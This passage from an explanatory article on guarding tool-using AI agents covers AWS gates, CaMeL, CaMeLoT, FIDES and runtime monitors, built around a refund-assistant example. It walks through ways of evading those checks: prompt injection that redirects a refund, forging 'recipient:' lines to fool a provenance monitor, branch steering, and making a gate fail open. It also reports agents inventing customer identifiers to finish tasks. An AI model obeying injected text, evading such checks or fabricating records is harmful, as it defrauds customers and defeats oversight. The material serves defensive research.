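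Approved rules go to either AWS's AgentCore Gateway or the open-source sandbox Strands Box. Both run outside the agent's software, so the agent can't change the rules, and it needs explicit permission to use tools. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) describes how the sandbox routes shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints. The checkpoints share one history, so a rule can block web requests after the agent reads customer data through any program. For configured services, the agent gets a placeholder instead of the real password, and the network checkpoint swaps in the password as requests leave the sandbox. A script that copied the placeholder could not use it to pay refunds from outside the sandbox.

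In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, AWS vice president Shawn Bice explains that the proof holds only for the policies and the system that the customer has specified and modeled, and that Greenlight is just one tool among several. A language model can still misinterpret a policy before that stage, when it turns plain English into a formal rule. AWS chief executive Matt Garman was less precise at the launch, where ITWeb reports he told the audience that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation" and no way for an agent to break a specified rule.

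The proof also depends on the gate that enforces the rules. AWS says the AgentCore Gateway enforces them on all tool traffic routed through it, which leaves out any tool the agent can reach another way. In Strands Box, the operating system controls access to files that a developer grants to the agent directly, and reads and writes to those files are not checked against the rules or recorded in the history. Marc Brooker of AWS acknowledges that the sandbox adds complex code to the trusted base, where bugs could let an agent bypass the policy.

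Bice suggests giving an airline's agent the rule that it must never leave a passenger stranded. If this means "never cancel a booking before confirming a replacement", it is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it. But if a storm cancels the flight, the passenger needs the agent to find another seat, and a gate cannot make it do so because it can only block actions.

### Failing open and failing closed

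Sometimes a gate cannot reach a decision, for example because its database is down or the classifier returns nonsense. In that case, a gate that *fails open* allows the call, and one that *fails closed* blocks it.

Failing closed, which means blocking calls when the check can't be completed, preserves a safety property because a blocked call in Ray's model has no outside effect and so can't cause a violation. Failing open lets calls through unchecked for as long as the fault lasts. An attacker who can cause the fault, perhaps by sending a request so long that the check times out, can choose when the rules aren't enforced.

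If the gate fails closed, nobody gets a refund while its database is down. For some tools, doing nothing is also harmful. Suppose the assistant had a tool to stop a parcel on its way to a fraudster. Blocking that call would let the parcel reach the fraudster, whereas stopping a legitimate parcel by mistake might delay it by a day. The shop could reasonably make the gate fail closed for issue_refund and send_email but open for the parcel tool.

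Whether a gate fails open may also depend on the rule. According to AWS's documentation, AgentCore rejects any request without a session number if the gate has rules about history, so it fails closed in that case. If those rules change, the service ends the current sessions, and each new session starts with an empty history. For R1, the gate then fails closed, because the customer has to pass the identity check again. A gate that relied on session history for R3 would fail open, because the customer's total would restart at zero.

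If an earlier event is missing from the history, a rule that permits an action only *after* that event usually errs on the safe side by blocking the action, but a rule that forbids an action because of that event can dangerously let it through. Dogwood's time limits have the same effect as missing history. According to *Tether* (2026), Dogwood's conditions look back at most 24 hours by default, so a rule that blocks an upload because of an earlier copy stops applying once the copy is more than a day old.

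A threshold can also determine whether a gate blocks or allows a call when its judge fails. In Ray's experiments, an unreadable answer from a judge counted as a score of 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 therefore blocks the call, but a threshold of 0.6 allows it. Somebody who raised the threshold to reduce false blocks would also make the gate fail open, perhaps without noticing.

Some checks never block anything. AWS offers a log-only mode that records what a policy would have decided, so that a team can test the policy before enforcing it. AWS also offers automated reasoning checks for the text of a model's answers. According to AWS's guide, these checks only report findings, and the application has to act on them. If the shop tests R3 in log-only mode and forgets to switch it to enforcement, the log will record the $20 refund as a violation, but the customer will still receive $510.

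## Keeping untrusted data from steering the agent

The shop's gate can enforce R1, R2 and R3 perfectly and still let a refund go to a thief. Suppose the shop adds a bank account number to the arguments of issue_refund so that it can refund customers whose cards have expired. A customer passes the identity check and asks for $120 back on order 4417. Below the complaint, the customer has pasted an email, apparently from the courier, saying that refunds for damaged goods must go to account 7731. A staff member approves the order and the amount, and the model copies the account number into the tool call. The gate allows the call because the steps are in the right order and the amount is correct, and the money goes to whoever wrote the email.

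### Prompt injection

The courier's email is a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker puts where a model will read it so that the model treats it as an instruction. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to delete all of its owner's emails. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains that these attacks work because software combines trusted instructions and strangers' text into one stream of tokens, and nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow only the trusted part.

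Newer models resist these attacks better. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models without any outside defense. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But these attacks were ready-made, and the paper notes that adaptive attackers in a large competition succeeded against every frontier model tested.

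### Writing the plan before reading the data

Willison's 2023 proposal divides the work between two models. A privileged model reads the trusted request and decides which tools to use. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's output by a variable name but never receives its content.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds an interpreter that tracks provenance, meaning where each piece of data came from and what it passed through. Suppose the customer has picked "refund" from a menu and entered an order number, so the shop's software can issue the trusted request "Handle a refund for order 4417." CaMeL then works as follows:

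1. The privileged model writes a complete plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It has seen the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the customer's message.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from the message, the interpreter asks the quarantined model, which returns a value in a fixed format, such as an account number.
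4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels on the arguments against the shop's policies.

| Step in the plan | Where the result comes from |
|---|---|
| Verify the customer's identity, and stop if the check fails | the shop's system |
| Read order 4417 | the shop's records |
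| Ask staff to approve the order and amount | the shop's staff |
| Have the quarantined model find the payout account in the message | the customer's message |
| Refund the price paid to that account | the payment service |

The courier's email cannot add a step to this plan, but it can still supply the account number. Debenedetti and colleagues found the same flaw in Willison's original design. In their example, a user asks to send Bob a document, and an attacker who has tampered with the meeting notes can replace Bob's address. In the refund plan, a policy could require the payout account to come from the shop's own customer record. The interpreter would then detect that the account number came from the email, and would refuse the call or ask a person.

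### What CaMeL guarantees

The main guarantee, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, is that every run stays within a plan that depends only on trusted information. Untrusted data may select one of the plan's existing branches, but it can't create a new one. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model's answers. Unlike a proof under the havoc assumption, this guarantee relies on the privileged model to write a sensible plan.

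*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines how much this guarantee achieves without any policies. It uses the banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needed a tool call that the plan should never contain. In the other 47, the attack could succeed using steps that the task itself might need, as the courier's email does, and only a policy can stop those attacks.

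Even in the first group, two attacks succeeded when Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the privileged model had written a program with a branch for every tool. The program had control-flow integrity, but an attacker could use it to call any tool.

Someone therefore has to decide which arguments are sensitive, which sources are trusted and who may read each kind of data. Willison doubts that ordinary users can manage this, and warns that people who get constant approval requests start saying yes to everything.

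The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first two agents handled the text as untrusted data, but one of them included it in a request to the third, which treated the whole request as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix puts instructions and data in separate fields, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and never with the fix.

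### The cost in completed tasks

Several groups have rerun CaMeL with newer models. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares an adapted version with a rival defense, and Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) compare CaMeL with their own extension, *CaMeLoT*. None of the runs in this table included attacks.

| Source and date | Test | Result with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, June 2026 | 97 AgentDojo tasks | 30% completed |
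| Garby and colleagues, July 2026 | 16 banking tasks, three runs each, policies off | 66.7% completed with GPT-5.2, 70.8% with MiMo-v2.5 |
| Garby and colleagues, July 2026 | the same tasks, policies on | 37.5% completed with either model |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, September 2026 | 97 AgentDojo tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5, policies on | 51% completed |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, October 2026 | 112 industrial tasks for teams of agents, five models, policies off | 21.6 percentage points fewer completed than without CaMeL, on average |

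The completion rates are not comparable with one another because the models and setups differ, but the table shows two separate causes of lower completion. The first is planning without seeing the data. It lowered completion by an average of 21.6 points across Peters-Gill and colleagues' five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so this loss may keep shrinking as models improve. The second is the policies, which cut completion by almost half in the banking tasks. Better planning won't recover all of that loss, because some tasks require what the policies forbid.

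Most of the failures in the industrial tasks occurred because the program had no branch for what the agent found. For example, when an agent could not get data for the requested dates, it returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without registering the substitution, which an ordinary agent might have noticed.

Planning is harder still for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a model write plans for what might happen on screen, including cookie banners and failed clicks. These plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo, and about half of their steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. The protected agents retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

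### Checking each plan before it runs

CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the tool call, so a plan that is bound to fail may first read records and send emails. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues published in September 2026, checks the whole plan before the first call. It resembles the search of a fixed workflow graph, except that the graph is new for every request:

1. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite-state machine. An "if" becomes two branches, and a loop becomes a free choice between another round and the exit.
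2. It labels each state with the tool in use, the tools used earlier and whether each argument is tainted, meaning that it may depend on an untrusted source. If the source will be known only at runtime, CaMeLoT assumes the value is tainted.
3. A model checker, nuXmv, tests the machine against rules in computation tree logic (CTL), which adds "on every path" (A) and "on some path" (E) to the usual temporal operators.
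4. If a rule fails, CaMeLoT describes the offending path in English and asks the privileged model for a new plan, up to a fixed number of attempts.
5. A plan that passes still runs under CaMeL's own checks.

The shop's rule about payout accounts would be

AG (issue_refund → ¬account_tainted).

The plan above breaks this rule at its last step. CaMeLoT would reject it before anyone asked the staff to approve it, and the privileged model could then rewrite the plan to take the account from the customer record.

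In their first test, Nikolaou and colleagues fully expressed 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies as CTL rules. Most of the other six depend on facts available only at runtime, such as who can read a shared file. They then ran both systems on the 97 tasks. In 22 tasks, both systems allowed plans that failed to do what the user wanted. On the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times, passing 42 plans and blocking 17. CaMeL alone passed another seven, which suggests that adding the earlier check can block some legitimate tasks, although CaMeLoT's repair step was mostly off in this test. The test contained no injections, so it measures agreement between the systems and not resistance to attack.

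The second test used a security analyst's workflow with seven rules, such as getting approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeLoT caught all seven hand-made violations, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the gap was expected. CaMeLoT also caught all four bad plans that a model wrote in response to prompts designed to elicit them.

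A third test concerned rules taken from the user's own request. Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in templates such as "*b* only after *a*", and ordinary code turned them into CTL. For 85 of the 97 tasks, the model identified exactly those actions that change something, such as sending a message, that the task required.

Because the model has already committed to a complete program, CaMeLoT can also check liveness properties, which a gate cannot enforce. The rule that an email must follow every refund becomes

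AG (issue_refund → AF send_email),

and the checker can confirm that every path from a refund leads to the email step. For steps that come after a loop, this requires assuming that the loop ends, which is reasonable because CaMeL's restricted Python excludes open-ended loops. The result is still weaker than a promise that the customer will get an email. CaMeLoT treats tools as black boxes, so the mail server might fail, and CaMeL might block the call at runtime. If the privileged model never produces an acceptable plan, nothing happens at all.

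Liveness rules are also easy to make too strong. One of the seven security rules requires the agent to disconnect the computer on every path, even though the analyst's job includes closing false alarms. A plan that investigates first and disconnects the computer only if the threat is real would fail this rule.

### Labels without a fixed plan

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Combined data is untrusted if any part is, and only people who may read every part may read the whole.

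The second label offers another way to enforce R4, the rule against emailing one customer's personal data to another. FIDES gives a model's output the combined labels of everything the model read. If customer A and the staff may read A's order, and customer B and the staff may read B's, then only the staff may read a text based on both, and FIDES would not let the assistant send it to A. This would catch even an indirect reference such as "your neighbor who bought the same lamp". It would also block a harmless email to A if B's record was in the context when the model wrote it.

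For the same reason, one untrusted message would make every later action untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted values in variables, as CaMeL does. If the planner needs information about a hidden value, a quarantined model can provide it in a restricted format, such as yes or no. A policy may then accept the answer, because a single bit is too small to contain an attacker's instructions.

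In 2025 tests with GPT-4o and policies enabled, FIDES completed between 41% and 59% of the tasks in each of AgentDojo's four environments. On average, its completion rate was about eight percentage points higher than that of a basic agent under the same kind of policies. With OpenAI's o1, the difference was 16 points. Costa and colleagues judged that no attack truly succeeded against FIDES. These models are now old, and the experiments did not use the restricted answers.

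FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which stops the agent from copying secret data to an outsider. An outsider may still learn something about that data by seeing which tools the agent calls. A stronger property, *noninterference*, requires that secret data make no difference to what an outsider sees, but Costa and colleagues considered it too restrictive for practical use.

Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL tracks some of these indirect leaks but misses others. Suppose a variable starts as "rich", and a program changes it to "not rich" only if the customer's balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that line, so CaMeL never labels the variable as secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the interpreter, can also leak secrets. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated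 attempts can reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language for agents and proved a version of noninterference for it in Lean. The proof covers the interpreter that actually runs the agent. With GPT-5.2, their agent completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the rate of CaMeL with its policies on. This was partly because the language allows exceptions called endorsements, in which the plan explicitly marks a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted.

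### What an attacker can still do

An attacker who cannot add a branch to an agent's plan may still be able to choose which branch the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The plan already includes a step for dismissing cookie banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) found that such attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an agent with separate privileged and quarantined models but no data policies.

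Their defense, COBRA, fixes limits for each branch in advance, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. If no trusted source can supply a critical value, COBRA asks the user for it before the run. None of the 199 attacks in their benchmark succeeded against COBRA, which retained 97% of the unprotected design's performance on normal tasks. But an attacker can still choose which branch runs by supplying a value within the limits. If the refund plan pays immediately when a photo shows damage and otherwise asks staff, a doctored photo leads to a payment. COBRA could ensure only that the payment goes to the right account and is not too large.

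Untrusted data can mislead an agent without changing which branch it takes. If a customer falsely claims that a lamp arrived broken, the plan still runs exactly as the shop intended. Provenance tracking would correctly record that the claim came from the customer, but not whether it is true. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes data that influenced a decision from data that supports it. Summaries have a similar weakness. Costa and colleagues note that an email can instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent then sends that summary to the right person through the right tool.

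The hardest cases are tasks whose next step has to depend on untrusted text. Costa and colleagues classified about 43% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks this way, but only 5% of its office tasks. The refund assistant faces the same problem if customers write freely instead of picking from a menu, because its next step then depends on what they wrote. The quarantined model could choose from a fixed list, such as "refund", "delivery question" and "other". An attacker could then make it choose the wrong option but couldn't add a new one.

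A fixed list doesn't help when the necessary value could be anything, such as an account number. In one banking task, the agent has to read a file and make the payment it describes. Garby and colleagues' agent resisted attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs, and in both failures the attacker had replaced this file with a different payment request. Without endorsements, the agent blocks the attack but can't do the legitimate task either.

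The shop can avoid this choice by having customers type the payout account into a form after they pass the identity check. The software can then label the number as the verified customer's own entry, and the policy can accept it. But a customer who believed the courier's email will still enter 7731.

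## Testing whether the checks work

The refund assistant now has formal rules, a proof about its code, a gate and a policy on payout accounts. The shop still has to run the assistant or study old runs to learn how often a customer with a broken lamp gets the money back, and whether the logs contain the facts that the rules need.

Some tests measure how well a check identifies recorded conversations in which the agent broke a rule. Others measure how many forbidden actions a gate blocks, or how often the agent finishes its tasks safely with the gate in place. A good result on one measure doesn't imply a good result on another.

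### Safe success

The safe success rate is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking any rule. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, write it as a formula. For each of n runs, let Rᵢ be 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Let Vᵢ be 1 if the agent breaks at least one rule and 0 if it breaks none. Then

success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ

safe success rate = (1/n) Σ Rᵢ(1 − Vᵢ).

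The difference between the two is the unsafe success rate, which counts runs that reach the right outcome by a forbidden route.

Suppose the shop tests the assistant on 100 conversations in which the customer is owed a refund. Without a gate, the assistant pays the correct refund in 70 of them, but in 20 of those it skips the identity check. It fails in the other 30, and in 10 of those it also breaks a rule, for example by refunding the wrong order. The shop then adds a gate, which blocks every violation. In 8 of the 20 conversations where the assistant had skipped the identity check, it now asks for the code and pays the refund. In the other 12 it gives up. A bug in the gate also blocks 3 legitimate refunds.

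| Outcome | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct refund, no rule broken | 50 | 55 |
| Correct refund, rule broken | 20 | 0 |
| No correct refund, no rule broken | 20 | 45 |
| No correct refund, rule broken | 10 | 0 |

The success rate falls from 70% to 55%, while the safe success rate rises from 50% to 55%. A manager who counted only completed refunds would think the gate had made the assistant worse, while one who looked only at violations would miss the 15 customers who no longer get their refunds.

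A gate that blocks only forbidden actions leaves every rule-abiding run unchanged, so it can't lower the safe success rate. In this example, only the bug lowers it. If the assistant had recovered from a block in 2 conversations instead of 8, the losses from the bug would have outweighed the gain, and safe success would have fallen to 49%.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) describes a test that a gate cannot pass by refusing everything. Each task comes in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as whether an approval exists, and the software replays the agent's chosen action in both. The shop could do something similar by running each conversation once with the right one-time code and once with a wrong one, and checking that the assistant pays only when the code is right.

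### Scoring old runs

*AgentVerify*, the April 2026 paper with the 23 rule templates, also tested how well its rules catch violations in recorded runs. An agent built on GPT-4-turbo worked through 15 invented scenarios, with three random seeds for each method. In one of the harder scenarios, the agent writes personal data to memory and passes it to an outside service three steps later. Each scenario had a safe counterpart to test for false alarms.

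| Method | Score | Equivalent out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-logic rules, checked after the run | 86.67% | 13 |
| Contracts, which are conditions on each action separately | 80.00% | 12 |
| Twenty hand-written rules, checked during the run | 46.67% | 7 |
| A text classifier based on BERT | 13.33% | 2 |
| Temporal-logic rules, checked during the run | 6.67% | 1 |

The paper calls these scores "verification accuracy", but in every row the score and the share of missed violations add up to 100%, so the score is in effect the share of violations caught. Temporal logic beat the simpler contracts by one scenario, and the difference was not statistically significant. With only 15 scenarios, a 95% confidence interval for the best score runs from roughly 62% to 96%. Each of the two leading methods gave the same results with all three seeds, so the repeats add little. The contracts raised slightly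 fewer false alarms, on 5% of safe runs compared with 8.3% for temporal logic. They may have caught nearly as many violations because, as the paper suggests, a condition on one action is enough to reveal the violation in many of the scenarios.

The bottom row matters more for a team that wants to prevent violations. Temporal-logic rules caught only one violation when checked during the run, because the monitor looked ahead a limited number of steps and most violations took more steps than that to unfold. The classifier's low score is weak evidence about current models, because BERT is a small language model from 2018 and this version was trained on only 200 labelled runs.

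AgentVerify uses model checking, as the search of the refund workflow did, but the model it checks is a single recorded run, so even a perfect score would have proved nothing about runs outside the test.

### Replaying recorded attacks

A much larger test of recorded runs came in October 2026. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed thousands of runs that other researchers had published. They used a temporal logic with variables for data and limits on time, and an existing program called MonPoly to check the formulas. They began with five general rules, each of the form

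G ∀a (risky(a) → O approved(a)),

where "risky" stands for one of five kinds of action: destroying something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or its settings.

| Recorded runs | Number of runs | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC, attacks built from individually harmless-looking calls | 483 | 71.8% |
| AgentDojo, successful attacks on GPT-4o | 1,931 | 70.1% |
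| AgentDojo, runs with no attack | 123 | 29.3% |
| R-Judge, runs that its creators labelled unsafe | 301 | 23.6% |
| R-Judge, runs that its creators labelled safe | 270 | 16.3% |

The rules flagged most of the attacks in the first two collections, but they also flagged nearly three in ten ordinary runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help choose runs for human review but are too imprecise to use as a gate. The rules did poorly on R-Judge because many of its unsafe runs involve bad advice, misinformation or leaked secrets, which a rule about the order of actions can't detect.

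The problem was in the data, not the monitoring software. Four monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged exactly the same 347 STAC attacks. But none of the AgentDojo runs contains an approval, so the condition "approved earlier" is always false and the rule flags every risky action. A list of keywords would have given the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where honest users also move money, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of ordinary runs.

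Better record-keeping alone would not have fixed this. An AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can never approve anything the agent proposes. STAC runs have several user messages, but only 3 of the 483 runs contain an approval before the harmful step. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues looked at 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. The benchmark's policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything, and in 52.5% of the runs the user gives permission before a change. These runs have no labelled attacks, so they cannot show how many attacks the rules would catch.

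None of the three attack collections records times either, so they could not be used to test rules such as "consent must be less than 24 hours old". Kekatos and colleagues therefore wrote their own logs, in which an export passes 12 hours after consent and fails 48 hours after it. This demonstrates that MonPoly can express and check such rules, but not how often real agents break them.

The mapping from events to propositions also had errors. An early version recognized approvals by searching tool names for fragments of words, including "ack" for "acknowledge". That fragment also appears in "Slack", so inviting somebody to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in the run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

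### Why provenance needs protection

Rules that use more of the data can separate attacks from ordinary work better. Kekatos and colleagues compare two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In the honest run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule that looks at the last call alone can't tell the two apart, but this one can:

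G ∀p (transfer(p) → O known_payee(p)).

On the banking runs, the general rule about money flagged 44% of ordinary runs, while the new rule flagged 24%. Detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. This comparison included only 25 ordinary runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Across 700 ordinary banking runs from many models, however, the new rule removed 75 false alarms. It can't add any, because it flags only transfers that the general rule would also flag.

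An attacker can write to the record that the new rule relies on. The first version treated an account as known if its number had appeared after a label such as "recipient:" anywhere in earlier messages. Kekatos and colleagues added one such line with the attacker's account number to each run that the rule had flagged. The rule then accepted that account in 94% of the banking runs, and a similar rule about email recipients failed in 99% of its runs. In the refund example, the fake courier could get such a monitor to treat the account as familiar just by writing "recipient: 7731".

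Their fix trusts an account number only if it appears in the answer to a lookup the agent itself made. With this change, none of the planted lines worked, and the rule caught as many attacks and flagged as many ordinary runs as before. The two versions give identical results on runs without planted lines, so a test without an attacker would not have revealed that the original version was unsound. The fix does not help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup. The rule also counts past senders as known, so an attacker might get into the genuine history by first sending the victim a cent.

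Kekatos and colleagues propose that every logged event carry twelve fields: timestamp, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, the state before and after, and a label for how far to trust the source. The shop's rules use several of these. R2 needs an approval number linked to an order and an amount, R3 needs times and running totals, and the payout policy needs the source of the account number and its trust label. Recording the fields takes the shop little extra work, since its own code already has most of them when it runs each tool.

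Replaying old runs also cannot show what would have happened with a gate in place. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule flagged some call before the final harmful one, and in another 17.7% a rule flagged the harmful call itself. A gate could have acted in time in those runs. But the recordings don't show how the agents would have responded to being stopped, and Ray's experiments showed that blocking a call changes what an agent proposes next.

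### Two studies with the agent running

Sah and colleagues ran agents with a check in place on customer-service tasks, and so did Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) in *Reason Less, Verify More*. The tasks came from the same family of benchmarks, but the results look contradictory.

| | Sah and colleagues, March 2026 | Reddy and colleagues, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 50 airline, 115 shop | 50 airline |
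| Agent's model | GPT-OSS-20B or GLM-4-9B | GPT-4o-mini |
| Check | The same model, with a prompt to act as verifier | Four short programs that read the database |
| When a call can get past the check | After three rejections in a row | If the checking program crashes |
| Main measure | Safe success | Correct final database |
| Headline result | Safe success under 5% in most settings | Success up from 29.6% to 42.0% |

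In the first study, the verifier read each proposed action and either approved it or sent it back with a reason. With GPT-OSS-20B on the shop tasks, it intercepted 94.1% of the proposals that broke a rule, but the agent almost never completed a task without a violation. The figures below are for the version in which the verifier's prompt also included the policy's rules.

| Model and tasks | Success, without → with verifier | Safe success, without → with verifier |
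|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe success was as low or lower without the verifier, so the verifier did not cause the low rates. But it did not raise them much either. The "tax" in the title refers to the extra computation. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

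Most of the violations were invented identifiers, which made up about 94% of GPT-OSS-20B's violations on the shop tasks. In one shop task, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent searched for a customer called John Doe with the zip code 12345. The search accepted the invented name, and the agent went on to complete the task. This run had no verifier, but a verifier would probably not have stopped it, because verifiers were instructed to approve any search for a customer's identity. That instruction was sensible, since the agent has to look customers up before it can verify them, but it also allowed the most common kind of violation. The 94.1% interception rate presumably leaves out most of these searches.

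The rule that let a proposal through after three rejections meant that the verifier could not guarantee anything, but it hardly affected the results. Only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier reached that point. When Sah and colleagues recalculated the results with those runs counted as failures, the number of successes fell by only one.

Agents also recovered poorly from rejections. When the verifier rejected an action for breaking a safety rule, GPT-OSS-20B went on to succeed in about a third of 25 airline cases and in none of three shop cases. The models tested are small by current standards, and Sah and colleagues acknowledge that larger ones may recover better.

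### What the deterministic gates did

Reddy and colleagues worked on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a newer version of the benchmark. Some of its tools carry out any well-formed request, including those the airline's policy forbids. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error. If an agent wrongly cancels a ticket, the tool reports success, and the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong.

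Their gates are small programs that look at the proposed call and the database before each change. One uses a booking's fare, age, insurance and flights already taken to decide whether it can be cancelled. Another checks baggage charges, a third blocks any change to the number of passengers, and the fourth requires the agent to read a record before changing it. When a gate rejects a call, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

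With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. With 15 new random seeds and 750 runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks in which the agent succeeded in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. In the first test, 25 of the 31 additional successes came on the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. The success rate on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

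The gates varied greatly in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked call. They included a fifth gate, about basic-economy tickets, that was not in the main test.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 100% |
| Read before writing | 90 | 78% |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% |
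| Basic economy | 18 | 83% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% |

Reddy and colleagues credit the cancellation gate with most of the improvement. It was the only one of the five gates whose removal lowered the success rate, and removing any of the others raised it. But removing it lowered the rate by only about 2 points, much less than the total gain of 12, so the audit is better evidence of the gate's accuracy than of how much it contributed. The baggage gate shows a risk for the shop. It gave the same answer every time, as a program should, but the answer was wrong in 40 of 42 cases.

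The cancellation gate was also hard to get around by lying, because it relied on the booking date in the database, which the customer's story can't change. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In tests with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1, agents with gates handled this task correctly 16 times out of 16, and agents without them did so at most once.

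Newer models may benefit as well, though the evidence is weaker. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the same gates, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and Reddy and colleagues did not repeat this test. On eight shop tasks, gates brought no improvement because the shop's tools already reject forbidden requests.

### Why the results differ

Reddy and colleagues' best gate compared a request with facts in the database, while Sah and colleagues' verifier was a small language model judging text that the same model had written. The violations also affected the task differently. An improper cancellation leaves the database wrong, so blocking it can turn a failure into a success. An invented customer number was often a shortcut to the right final state, so blocking it would turn an unsafe success into a failure unless the agent found a legitimate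 way to reach that state.

The scores are not comparable either. Reddy and colleagues counted a run as successful if the database ended up correct, even if the agent had skipped a confirmation. By that measure, Sah and colleagues' agents with the policy-aware verifier succeeded in 23% to 25% of the airline tasks, not far below GPT-4o-mini without gates. Nobody has reported how many of GPT-4o-mini's 42% were also safe.

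So the first study doesn't show that enforcement makes safe success rarer, and the second doesn't show that gates make it more common. Neither counted safe successes under a gate that enforced a whole policy exactly. Reddy and colleagues also wrote and evaluated their gates on the same 50 tasks, and their replication changed the random seeds but not the tasks. Part of the gain may come from the explanation the agent receives with each rejection, and they did not test whether a more forceful prompt would have achieved the same gain. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five attempts.

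A study from November 2026 comes closer to filling the gap. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, describe a system in which the model first writes a plan as a small program. Dafny, the proof checker from the PocketFlow work, tests the plan against the rules, and the model revises it if it fails. During the run, a monitor checks every call, and an agent whose call it blocks can consult the plan for another way forward. Task by task, He and colleagues report both completion and safe completion. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

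| Tasks | Completed, no guard | Completed safely, no guard | Completed safely, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files, documents and terminal | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

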